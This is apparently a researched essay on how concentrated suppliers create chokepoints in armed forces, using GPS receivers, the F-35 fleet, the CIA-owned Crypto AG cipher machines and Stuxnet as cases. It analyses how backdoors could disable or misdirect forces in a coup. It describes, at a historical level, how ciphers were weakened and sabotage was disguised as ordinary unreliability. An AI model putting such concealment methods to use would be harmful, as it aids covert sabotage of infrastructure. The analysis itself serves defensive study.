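If every receiver had used Trimble's software, the same few bits could have disrupted GPS reception across the armed forces. This is the clearest case so far of variety limiting a failure in real military equipment. Every receiver got the same broadcast, but differences in how manufacturers had implemented the same specification kept the failure from spreading.

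The drawback of having many makers is that each can make its own mistakes. Two weeks after the upgrade, a different set of receivers developed a timing problem, which GPS World's specialists thought was unrelated. The GPS office reported several receiver anomalies in about a year and traced them all to equipment that didn't follow the specification. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *Known Problem With Certain GPS Devices* (2014) describes a similar problem that affected civilian users that year. Some chipsets ignored the part of the signal that shows whether a satellite is healthy, and devices containing them suffered intermittent outages while GPS itself worked as designed. A mixed force may have small failures like these fairly often, but a lower risk of one that stops everything.

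Variety among receivers doesn't help in the same way when the signal is wrong. In January 2016 the control station sent incorrect time parameters to 15 satellites over about 14 hours, according to a presentation by the Space and Missile Systems Center, the Air Force organisation then responsible for GPS. Some receivers may cope with bad data better than others, but none can get the right data from a satellite that isn't sending it.

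The control station is therefore a much more serious chokepoint than any receiver maker. An attack through it would also avoid the delays of attacks through software updates, because a broadcast reaches every receiver that is switched on, wherever it is. But the station is poorly suited to taking command of weapons, because false data from a satellite would reach every military receiver in view, including those in any weapons the attacker already controlled, and each weapon would react in its own way. The Air Force said in 2010 that nobody had ever breached GPS. CBS News reported that a backup station in California could take over if an attack knocked out the control station at Schriever.

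### Who makes military receivers now

The 1% figure reflects Trimble's small share of the market more than variety in general. DOT&E describes two other products as the most common military receivers, a handheld set called the DAGR and a module built into ground equipment, and puts their numbers in the hundreds of thousands. Rockwell Collins supplied the DAGR under a follow-on contract worth $450 million, according to Defense Daily's *Rockwell Collins Receives $450 Million Contract For DAGR*. If 200,000 of the 800,000 receivers had been DAGRs, a fault in that product would have reached a quarter of the total. A saboteur would prefer the company with the most customers, while an accidental fault can occur at any company.

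A few firms dominate the market for the newest receivers, which use M-code, a stronger encrypted signal that is harder to jam. The Pentagon gave the original contracts for M-code receiver cards, the circuit boards that process the signal, to L3Harris, Raytheon and Rockwell Collins. BAE Systems bought the Collins military GPS business in July 2020, as Inside GNSS's *Contract for New M-Code and GNSS ASIC* reports, and the same three businesses won the contracts for the next generation. The main programme now consists of an L3Harris card for ground vehicles and a Raytheon card for aircraft and ships. The companies also make variants for particular weapons. GAO says these variants use the same chips and much of the same software.

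Trimble is still a supplier too. Its contract for military receivers is worth up to $18 million and runs until April 2029, according to Defense Daily, and HigherGov's *FA880724DB001* lists M-code models under that contract. The Air Force has also chosen Trimble and BAE for early work on a new receiver card for ships and aircraft, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *AFLCMC Partners with Space Systems Command*.

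If three firms shared the market equally and each used one design in all its receivers, a fault in one firm's design would affect a third of the receivers, not 1%. The real shares are probably unequal, and a fault in the L3Harris card might disable many ground vehicles without affecting aircraft.

Chip production is even more concentrated, with one company, GlobalFoundries, making all the specialised chips for the first generation of M-code cards. It is phasing out their production, so the Pentagon arranged to buy nearly a million in bulk, which it expects to last until 2030. The total number of receivers may eventually exceed a million. These chips have no civilian buyers and nearly all of them are destined for military equipment, so tampering with them at the factory would reach military users more reliably than tampering with commercial parts sold through middlemen. But the receiver companies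 have their own chip designs, so one alteration wouldn't necessarily work in all of them.

Delays in introducing M-code have, for now, preserved some of the variety among older receivers. The Pentagon has issued waivers that let hundreds of types of weapon keep using them. Support for even these receivers is concentrated, since the government's solicitation for repairs and engineering services, *Defense Advanced Global Positioning System (GPS) Receiver (DAGR)*, names BAE as the only contractor for the DAGR.

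## The F-35: one design flown by many air forces

The American armed forces buy GPS receivers from several makers, which kept Trimble's fault from spreading. But they have moved towards a single design for fighters. The F-35, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, is replacing the F-16 in the US Air Force and the Harrier and older Hornets in the Marine Corps, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Allies are buying it too, with 19 foreign partners and customers according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*. The worldwide fleet has more than 1,300 aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

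The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. The main software comes in two lines, one for each generation of the onboard computers, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. For an attacker who works through those computers, the generation therefore matters more than whether the aircraft is an A, B or C.

### What the users share

The two generations are Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2) and Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). Each consists of the main mission computers, a memory system and the cockpit displays, with matching software.

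Before a mission, ground crews load the jet with mission data files, which describe enemy radars and air defences. The jet uses them to identify threats and suggest a route where it will be hard to detect. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that a US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for eleven countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia. The countries pay the whole cost, but US policy doesn't let them run independent tests outside the United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the files, but the US refused in 2009, according to the defence writer Bill Sweetman.

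The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with ODIN. The network also tracks maintenance and connects to the system that supplies spare parts. Users draw those parts from a shared global pool, and the US government owns each part until someone installs it in an aircraft. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't have records of how many parts it has bought or where they all are. If someone discovered a backdoor in a batch of parts, finding the rest of the batch without those records could be as slow as the search for Trimble's receivers.

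Backdoors could also be added during repairs. Many of the jet's electronic boxes are sealed, and users have to send them to designated facilities for maintenance. A corrupt facility could tamper with boxes from several countries without access to the factory. DOT&E calls the refurbishment of such parts a "high interest area", and its testers finished a report on it in fiscal year 2025. But they carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for that year, mainly because their team had lost staff. They have also had to work on permanently grounded aircraft, which limits what they can learn.

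Israel is the only user to have negotiated the right to fly its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad. An attack through the logistics network might therefore miss Israel's jets, but an attack through the mission computers could still reach them.

### Technology Refresh 3

TR-3 was supposed to be ready in April 2023, according to Defense One's *F-35 to get new software this summer*. Lockheed began building jets with the new computers before they worked properly, and the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s from July 2023 to July 2024. Up to 110 finished aircraft went into storage.

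GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes problems in the hardware and the software. The design of the main processor was immature, so its supplier delivered too few processors, and those it did deliver were late and had defects. The software sometimes didn't start, and it was unstable on the ground and in the air, with faults that affected the radar and the cockpit displays. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

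Deliveries resumed because the Pentagon agreed to take jets that couldn't fight. Lockheed produced a cut-down version of the software that switched off some combat functions the older jets already had. The Pentagon held back about $5 million per aircraft and used the jets for training. By the end of September 2025 Lockheed had delivered 812 F-35s to the US services. Of these, 158 had TR-3, and DOT&E found that none of the 158 was capable of combat.

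They still could not fly in combat in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, although Lockheed had planned to start delivering combat-capable ones that year. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reports that the Marine Corps also received six of the newest jets with no radar, because the new model is late. The old radar doesn't fit them because the new one needs a different bulkhead.

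Without any attacker, faults in TR-3's computers and software have kept about a fifth of the American F-35 fleet out of combat. These faults were obvious, and testers found them before anyone relied on the jets in a war, but a planted backdoor would be designed to pass those tests. It might also be easier to hide in software that often goes wrong, because the Defense Science Board has warned that a malicious insertion can look like a design flaw.

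### Two generations in one fleet

The other 654 American jets had the older computers and kept flying. F-35s fought in the 2026 operations against Venezuela and Iran, and The Aviationist estimates that more than 300 American jets without TR-3 would be ready for use at any time. The Pentagon wanted every jet to have the new computers eventually and had not planned the mixture as a defence, but the slow changeover meant that a TR-3 fault could not ground the whole fleet.

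Having two separate generations gives less protection than it might seem to, because work on TR-3 also delayed the software for the older jets. The last planned TR-2 release was due in March 2023 but was still not in service at the end of September 2025. It had needed at least thirteen versions instead of the planned three, and testers had stopped work on it for months because of serious faults. The older jets could keep using the previous release, but that would help little if that release contained the backdoor.

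The two lines of software also have a common origin. DOT&E describes TR-3's capability as a "rehost" of TR-2's, meaning that developers moved existing functions onto new computers. Replacing an old processor would remove a backdoor in it, but a backdoor in the code that steers a weapon or identifies a target might move to the new computer.

The older generation is also shrinking. A US Navy depot finished converting its first F-35Bs from TR-2 to TR-3 in 2026 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). In October the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more American jets, if Congress approves the money (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*). If 850 new jets all have TR-3 or something newer, they and the existing 158 would make up about 61% of the American fleet, even if no more old jets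 were converted and none retired. Britain has a mixed fleet too. Fewer than 30% of its F-35Bs had the configuration for Block 4, the package of new capabilities that depends on TR-3 (Thomas, 2026, *Snapshot*).

### The "kill switch" dispute

In early March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in several European countries then asked whether Washington could also use a hidden "kill switch" to disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. The Independent reported that Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German diplomat, had told the newspaper Bild that Germany could consider cancelling its order if it had to fear the same treatment as Ukraine. Canada and Portugal said they were reconsidering which fighters to buy.

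The denials came quickly but varied in strength. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said his country had "no indication" that such a thing was possible and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defence department went further and ruled out any remote control or blocking of the jets, in a statement that their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reposted as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*. Later in March, the Pentagon's F-35 office said "there is no kill switch".

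It isn't clear how the Swiss could be so sure. *Der Kampfjet ist Teil eines elektronischen Gesamtsystems* (Häsler and Mäder, 2021), an article in the Swiss newspaper NZZ, describes how Switzerland was checking the jets it was then considering. The procurement agency studied the design of the systems and sent the manufacturers a detailed list of questions. It did not reverse-engineer the software or ask for the complete source code, because it thought both methods inefficient. Its approach was a reasonable way to judge whether a company is careful, but it was poorly suited to catching a dishonest one. The agency may have done more since 2021, but the article gives some reason to think the Swiss denial was based on trust in the supplier rather than an independent finding.

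The Pentagon is much better placed to know whether a kill switch exists, but it would presumably deny a real one too. A better reason to doubt that one exists is that the United States flies more than 800 F-35s itself, and a switch might endanger them. Washington could avoid this by putting the switch only in exported aircraft, but then it would have to keep a separate version secret from the many people who build, test and repair the jets. Under the Swiss contract, Switzerland's jets must be of the same standard as everybody else's.

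Most experts were more worried about the jets' dependence on American support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the jets would "quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks, though the United States could not take remote control of them. Without software updates they could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. TWZ reached a similar conclusion and found no evidence of a kill switch.

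### Sudden denial, slow loss and command

A kill switch would be a sudden form of denial, grounding every jet at a moment the attacker chose. The public evidence doesn't show that anyone can do this to the F-35. Häsler and Mäder reported that fighters have no permanent connection to their manufacturers in flight, and that Swiss crews carried data to and from the aircraft on physical storage devices. This makes a remote command harder to deliver, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that activates on a set date or arrives in a routine update. Häsler and Mäder also warned that a failure of the maintenance computers could ground a fleet, so an attacker could get much the same result without tampering with the jets.

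Switzerland could in principle refuse updates, but it prefers to fly its jets in the same configuration as the manufacturer's country because this is cheaper, closes security holes and adds new functions. A malicious update accepted by that country's air force would therefore probably reach Switzerland too.

The evidence for a slow loss of readiness is much better. The share of time that American F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time that they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. GAO attributes the poor performance to shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, among other things, though part of the 2025 drop came from accepting TR-3 jets that couldn't fight. The United States owns the spare parts, so a country that had lost access to them would surely do worse.

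It is hard to say how much worse things would get, or how fast, and neither Pettyjohn nor TWZ puts a number on "quickly". An operator can cut a satellite link at once, but a fighter can keep flying on parts its owner has in stock or takes from other jets. The closest precedent is Turkey, which Washington expelled from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey didn't receive jets it had already paid for, which proves that the United States is willing to exclude an ally but doesn't show how long a working fleet would last.

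A slow loss of working jets is a serious threat to a country that quarrels with its supplier for months. It is less useful to someone who wants to seize power over a weekend, because most of the jets that were ready at the start would still be ready at the end. It also needs no backdoor, since the supplier only has to stop sending supplies. Under the F-35 programme's arrangements, the supplier keeps the technical data that users would need to make repairs themselves. GAO reports that even American mechanics can't fix some corrosion without the contractor's help. US law now favours a modular approach, which is meant to reduce this sort of dependence.

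No public evidence suggests that a backdoor would let an attacker take command of an F-35. According to Häsler and Mäder, controllers on the ground can send a fighter information and some written orders over its data link, but can't steer it. An attacker might instead deceive the pilot. False coordinates could lead the pilot to attack the wrong target, and a doctored mission data file could hide an enemy radar. Either deception would require detailed knowledge of the aircraft and the mission, and the pilot or the crew of another aircraft might notice the mistake.

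But the F-35 does reduce the adaptation work that command requires. An attacker who learned to manipulate its mission computers might be able to reuse those methods on hundreds of jets in many countries, with some changes for each generation. The pilot would then be a more important protection than hardware variety.

### From a shared design to coverage

The share of an air force that a compromised F-35 would affect depends on what else that air force flies. The US Air Force told Congress in October 2026 that it needs 1,509 fighters in combat units by 2035, and Scanlon reports that F-35As would make up about 40% of that planned fleet, or roughly 600. That is a large share for one design, but about 900 fighters would be other types.

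The split between two generations could reduce that figure. A fault limited to TR-3 jets would affect about 8% of the planned fighters if those jets made up the same share of the F-35As as they did of all American F-35s in September 2025. The new orders might raise that share to 61%, in which case the fault would affect about 24%. If the Air Force converted every jet to TR-3, the figure would return to 40%.

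A small country can end up with only one type of fighter. Switzerland is buying 36 F-35As to replace its F/A-18s and F-5s from 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II*. Once the old jets are gone, every Swiss fighter will be an F-35. The new jets will also come from the same production run and must, by contract, meet the Block 4 standard, so Switzerland may not have an older generation to fall back on as the United States did. Losing all 36 would still not give anyone control of the Swiss army, because its soldiers and ground weapons don't depend on the jet's computers.

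Switzerland could have bought two types of fighter, at a higher price. A European jet alongside the F-35 would have given it a second source of parts, software and mission data. It would have helped less with communications and navigation because, according to the Swiss defence department, all Western fighters, including European ones, use the American Link 16 data link and GPS. The United States supplies the encryption keys for Link 16 whichever aircraft Switzerland buys. The department maintains that the F-35A can fight effectively without Link 16 or GPS, which would make the two systems less of a chokepoint than they appear.

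Justin Bronk, an air power researcher quoted in RUSI's *If there is a 'kill switch' in the F-35* (2025), thinks a country would probably need a decade of vast investment to become completely independent of the Americans. He wrote on X that the F-35's mission data and logistics network are not the main problem for a country that also relies on American targeting, satellites and munitions.

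## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines sold to governments and armies

Unlike buyers of the F-35, the customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, did not know which country they depended on. Governments and armies used its machines to encrypt their messages and trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral. From June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company, which they had bought for about $7 million through trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until the business was sold off in 2018.

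The operation, best known by its later codename, Rubicon, is the clearest known case of one supplier giving an attacker access to many countries' armed forces. Most details come from a 96-page history the CIA wrote in 2004 and the recollections of BND officers, both obtained by journalists. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's committee on the intelligence services (GPDel), judged the CIA history authentic but found mistakes in what it says about Switzerland. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* calls both accounts self-congratulatory but trusts the main story, because the Germans wrote theirs to correct the Americans' and the two still agree on the essentials. The success rates are less certain because they are the agencies' own figures.

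### How the machines were weakened

A cipher machine of this kind produces a long, apparently random stream of characters and mixes it with the message. A receiving machine with the same settings produces the same stream and removes it. If the stream repeats too soon or follows a pattern, codebreakers who have enough messages and computing power can work it out.

Rubicon's designers mostly weakened this stream. The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys, and the codebreakers still had to intercept and solve each message. Dover and Aldrich reject earlier claims that the machines revealed their keys. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed technical history, mentions one exception, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

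The CX-52, a mechanical machine from the early 1950s, used wheels with pins to produce the stream. Some settings made the stream short and easy to break. In 1965 Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency (NSA), designed a variant whose stream took longer to repeat but followed a pattern he could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as the more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

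Electronic machines replaced the wheels with shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The bit at one end becomes output, and a combination of selected bits fills the gap at the other. A simple 16-bit register repeats after at most 65,535 steps, so designers combine several in complicated ways, which makes a deliberate pattern hard to spot. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) thought the obvious way to rig more modern machines would be to make the keys less random than they look.

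The change to electronics could have ended the agencies' access. Instead it improved their access, because the NSA now designed the part of the machine that mattered. By the late 1970s its algorithm ran as software on a Motorola microprocessor, and Crypto AG sold it in a desktop machine, a portable one and a unit bolted underneath a teleprinter. Crypto Museum gives these figures for about 1980:

| Type of machine | Share of intercepted traffic the NSA could read |
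|---|---|
| Crypto AG's older mechanical machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines designed under the agencies' influence | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival | 7% |

### A different weakness for each customer

In the early 1950s Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, agreed as a favour to his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The CIA put this into a written contract in 1960. After Brazil bought a model that was unbreakable if used properly, Hagelin persuaded it to swap the machines for ones whose messages the Americans could read.

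Some of the tailoring needed no change to the machine. In 1963 the CIA and the NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely. Two armies could then own the same model but only one would be safe, and an inspector who took both machines apart would find no difference.

After 1970 the owners also kept two versions of the algorithms, one secure and one that let them read the messages. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland were supposed to get the secure version, but the Americans kept removing allies from that group, including Italy, Greece, Spain, Turkey and eventually Belgium. The BND objected to spying on its allies this way.

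Crypto AG did more tailoring after customers complained. In 1976 Italy and Egypt found that the H-460, the company's first electronic machine, was weak. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted a new algorithm unique to each customer. The NSA could still read messages from all the machines, though it needed more computing power. Chile later threatened to change suppliers but stayed after the company promised it an exclusive algorithm. Having some variety among their ciphers didn't protect the customers, because the same people had designed or approved every version.

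### How many countries, and how much of their traffic

Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write in *Operation Rubicon* that Crypto AG sold to over sixty countries, while Dover and Aldrich put the number at over 120. The two figures seem to count different things. Scroll.in reports in *India among 120 countries that CIA spied on for decades using Swiss* that the company sold to more than 120 countries after the Second World War, and that the leaked files identify at least 62 clients. Crypto Museum lists 62 states and the United Nations as targets, but its list is probably incomplete. The larger figure covers several decades and presumably includes countries that were allowed secure machines, so it overstates how many governments' messages the agencies could read at any one time.

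Crypto AG had at least 80% of its market at its height. The Washington Post, which obtained the CIA history together with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that the company's machines at times accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and would have read 29% or less without its hold on the company. Crypto AG would therefore have accounted for about half of what the NSA could read. Dover and Aldrich put the share at more than half in the early 1980s, but only for the NSA group that covered the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia.

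Much of this traffic was diplomatic. There is less evidence about armed forces, though it includes several large customers. The Italian Army ordered 280 H-460s, the Syrian Army used the voice encryptor that leaked its key, and the Argentine Navy had the portable machines, but the Argentine Army bought many of its cipher machines from Israel.

### The countries that escaped

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. The operation therefore gave the United States no direct access to the communications of the two armed forces that worried it most, although it learned something about the Soviet Union from other countries' messages. Compromising a dominant vendor exposes only those who buy from it, and the countries with the most to fear from the vendor's allies are the most likely to avoid that vendor.

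GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and thinks it helped that the authorities could check the designs and even influence them. This is possible only with a supplier that develops and builds its products in Switzerland, so GPDel concluded that it would be irresponsible for the government to buy encryption from abroad. The Swiss F-35s will nevertheless depend on American encryption keys for their Link 16 data link.

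Other countries could switch suppliers, but many of the alternatives were also under Western control. Egypt grew suspicious and turned to one of them, Mils Electronic in Austria, though Crypto Museum is unsure how far the control of that company went. The museum's list of cipher companies, based on CIA and BND documents, has three that the agencies owned, fourteen that they controlled and two, Gretag and the Australian firm RanData, that they did not. A buyer choosing from it at random would have had about a one-in-ten chance of finding an independent maker, though the list is incomplete and covers several decades.

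The agencies worked to keep it that way. Western services offered new companies help with export licences and algorithms in return for products whose encrypted messages the services could read. They also spread damaging stories about Gretag's machines. The United States and Britain supplied NATO countries with cipher machines at very low prices, partly to discourage European companies from developing rivals. A customer who counted the brands on the market would have had a false sense of security, much as counting the names on chips overstates the number of independent companies behind Russian weapons.

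### Keeping the secret inside the company

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. The rest were ordinary engineers and salesmen whose efforts to make good products constantly endangered the operation. In the 1970s Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired weak algorithms for Austria, Yugoslavia and Syria after those customers complained. The NSA lost access to the Syrian traffic, and the chief executive dismissed Frutiger in 1977. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and left of his own accord.) His colleague Jürg Spörndli found that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the company's new flagship machines. A newly hired engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm the NSA couldn't break, and the company built 50 machines containing it before the agency could replace it. The owners allowed the sale of those machines because the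 buyers were banks.

Two heads of research who knew the secret could not handle angry customers and suspicious staff, so around 1980 the agencies that owned the company recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor whom both sides respected, with help from Swedish intelligence. He stayed for about fifteen years. He replaced his colleagues' strong algorithms with ones the NSA could break, and had to justify the replacements to those colleagues. He openly discussed the old weaknesses with customers, explained that they predated him and offered a repair. His new algorithm of 1981 withstood the attack that had exposed the previous one, but the NSA could read its messages just as easily.

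After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina discovered that British and American intelligence had broken its communications. It summoned Widman to Buenos Aires, where he blamed an old voice scrambler known to be insecure and insisted that the digital machines were safe. The Argentines accepted this and kept buying from Crypto AG.

### Why suspicious customers stayed

The secret lasted a long time despite frequent leaks, and Widman's talent only partly explains why. The journalist James Bamford described an arrangement between Hagelin and the NSA in a 1982 book. Four years later, President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify bombing Tripoli. The agencies feared that customers would realize their machines were rigged, but hardly any did.

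Dover and Aldrich argue that many customers were making a reasonable choice. Replacing a country's cipher machines was expensive, and the new supplier might be no better. A government also had to consider whom it was hiding its messages from. Argentina could accept the Americans reading them as long as Chile couldn't, and Pakistan worried more about India than about the United States. This reasoning failed Argentina when its enemy was Britain, an American ally. It also doesn't explain why Iran, which had every reason to fear the Americans, remained a loyal customer. The agencies deciphered 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, 80 to 90% of the country's traffic.

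Dobson and colleagues emphasise how Crypto AG handled complaints. When a customer became suspicious, the company covered up the problem or sold them an upgrade, which was no more secure but usually reassured them. A faulty cipher is easy to pass off as an honest mistake, and a company that offers a repair looks responsive.

The worst damage came from Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who didn't know the secret. Iran arrested him in March 1992 and held him for nine months. The company dismissed him soon after his return, although the CIA and the BND wanted to stay on good terms with him, and he told the press that the machines were rigged. Swiss federal police examined some machines and found no proof. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines, but it did not tell the political leadership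 and was collecting technical details so that it could break the ciphers itself. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

Anyone who plants a weakness in a widely used product has to expect rivals to find it. Several countries, including Switzerland, benefited from a backdoor that others had planted. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed a codebreaking alliance of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France, which also broke Crypto AG's ciphers, according to Crypto Museum. The Soviet Union broke them too, according to Dover and Aldrich. During the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s, some of the KGB's best information came from the Greek ambassador's cables to Athens. Greece was a NATO member, so the same weakness exposed an American ally's messages to both Washington and Moscow.

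### From reading messages to controlling forces

Crypto AG's customers had very different armed forces, but the variety of their weapons did not protect them from its rigged cipher machines. This supports the chokepoint argument, but only for interception, which does not require knowledge of each weapon.

Interception is also the easiest effect to hide, because the customer's machine still works and the message still arrives. The operation probably survived so many leaks mainly because nobody could point to anything that had gone wrong. If the NSA failed to solve a message, nobody outside noticed, and it could try again later with a faster computer.

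Crypto AG's access to its customers would have been just as useful for disabling their machines. Customers trusted its engineers, and when the company repaired the portable machines in 1979, it did so by installing three new memory chips. It could presumably have supplied chips that failed. But older machines worked by hand and had no link to the outside, so nobody could have switched them off remotely. Even if all the machines had failed at once, only encrypted messages would have stopped. Weapons would still have worked, and commanders could have used couriers or risked sending messages over unencrypted radio. The sabotage would also have worked only once, because every customer would have known whom to blame, and the owners would have lost an intelligence source that paid for itself.

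To take command of forces, an attacker who had worked out a cipher's key could in principle use it to forge orders as well as read messages. A convincing order would get the recipients to operate their own weapons, so the attacker would need no technical knowledge of each one. The published histories describe an operation that read messages, not one that forged them. A forger would have to imitate each force's language, procedures and chain of command, and officers could query a strange order. One forged order might succeed, but sending hundreds on the same day to units that talk to each other would be much more likely to expose the attacker.

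Crypto AG's managers could explain a weak algorithm as a design that had aged badly, even to their own engineers. Such excuses would work less well for a hidden function that shuts a machine down or lets an outsider control it, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for one. An engineer like Frutiger who found such a function would have had proof of sabotage, so the owners would have needed more insiders or more luck.

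The way this access was spread also made it more useful for spying than for seizing power. Rubicon reached dozens of countries, but sometimes only part of a country's forces. In Argentina, Crypto AG's machines gave access to the navy, while much of the army's equipment came from another supplier.

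## Stuxnet and SolarWinds: wide access, few targets affected

The CIA and the BND could read their targets' messages without knowing anything about the targets' weapons. The makers of Stuxnet had a harder job because they wanted to damage machinery. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, was designed to break centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

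Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to take control of someone else's equipment, so it gives some idea of how much work it would take to do the same to a weapon. It was not a supply-chain backdoor in the strict sense, because its makers apparently infected contractors' computers instead of tampering with a product before delivery.

### One target among 100,000 infected computers

By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). Each copy carried a record of the computers it had passed through. The researchers used the copies they collected to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

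Stuxnet spread so widely because the computers it infected were similar. They ran Windows, and many organisations use the same Siemens software and industrial controllers (the small computers that operate valves and motors) as Natanz did. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Langner (2013) suggests that contractors at the plant took infected laptops to their other clients, whose own contractors spread the infection further.

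Nearly all of the organisations Stuxnet infected suffered no physical damage. Stuxnet looked for Siemens controllers in a particular arrangement, and the later version also checked for enough motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. If it didn't find this equipment, it left the machinery alone.

Those checks were deliberate, so the small number of victims doesn't prove that variety protected everybody else. A less careful attacker could probably have used the same access to stop controllers in many other plants. The better evidence that variety protects is how much Stuxnet's makers had to know to damage even one plant.

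### Why the attackers had to know the plant

Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers: the ordinary computers it spreads through, the controllers it manipulates and the equipment it damages. Someone who knows Windows and Siemens controllers well can attack the first two layers but won't know what makes a centrifuge break.

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges followed an obsolete design and broke so often that Iran had added an unusual protection system, which isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure while the cascade kept running. An attacker who tampered with a few valves at random might have achieved nothing, because the plant was built to tolerate faults.

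The early version of Stuxnet therefore attacked the protection system, raising the pressure while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its designers had to know how Iran had grouped the centrifuges, which valves and sensors served each group, how the protection system would respond and how much strain the rotors could take.

The attackers also needed somewhere to practise. Falliere and colleagues point out that every controller is set up differently, so the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control equipment. Langner argues that they must also have had a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react quite differently from full ones.

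The knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade, which would have made the early version useless. A backdoor adapted to one release of a missile's guidance software might likewise become useless after the next upgrade.

Stuxnet's makers also could not count on directing the attack while it was under way, because the computers used to program the controllers probably had no internet connection. Stuxnet therefore had to carry all its instructions with it. According to Langner, its makers had no technical means of calling it off. Fixed instructions were good enough for this target because the centrifuges ran the same way every day.

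### The effort and the damage

Work on Stuxnet took years. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues date the oldest known version to November 2007 at the latest and say its development may have begun as early as November 2005. For the later version, Falliere and colleagues suggest a scenario, which they call speculation, in which five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers, worked for about six months.

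Taken at face value, that is only 2.5 to 5 person-years of programming. Attacks on twenty platforms would then take 50 to 100 person-years, which many governments could easily fund. But Langner thinks Stuxnet needed the resources of a state mainly for gathering intelligence, getting into the plant and, above all, testing. If so, variety makes attacks harder mostly because each new platform requires another set of plans and test rig. AI that makes programming cheaper would not by itself supply these. A foreign government would have to steal or build them, while a usurper with allies among the country's own weapons contractors might already have them.

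Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development budget went into disguising the damage as ordinary unreliability. A usurper might save some of that money, because a backdoor would have to stay hidden only until the day of the coup. The later version of Stuxnet suggests that an attack can be much simpler when its makers worry less about discovery. It changed the speed of the centrifuges instead of their pressure, and Langner judges the earlier attack to have been about ten times more complex.

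It is hard to say how much damage Stuxnet did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 11.5% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Up to 10% broke in a normal year, but this loss seems to have happened within a few months. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, partly because a motor speed written into its code closely matched that of Iran's centrifuges. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor drives Stuxnet targeted.

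Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back two years. That seems high, since the plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking, although it stayed well below their design capacity. Langner also argues that Stuxnet's makers never wanted to destroy the plant all at once. Iran kept thousands of spare centrifuges, and sudden mass destruction would have revealed the sabotage.

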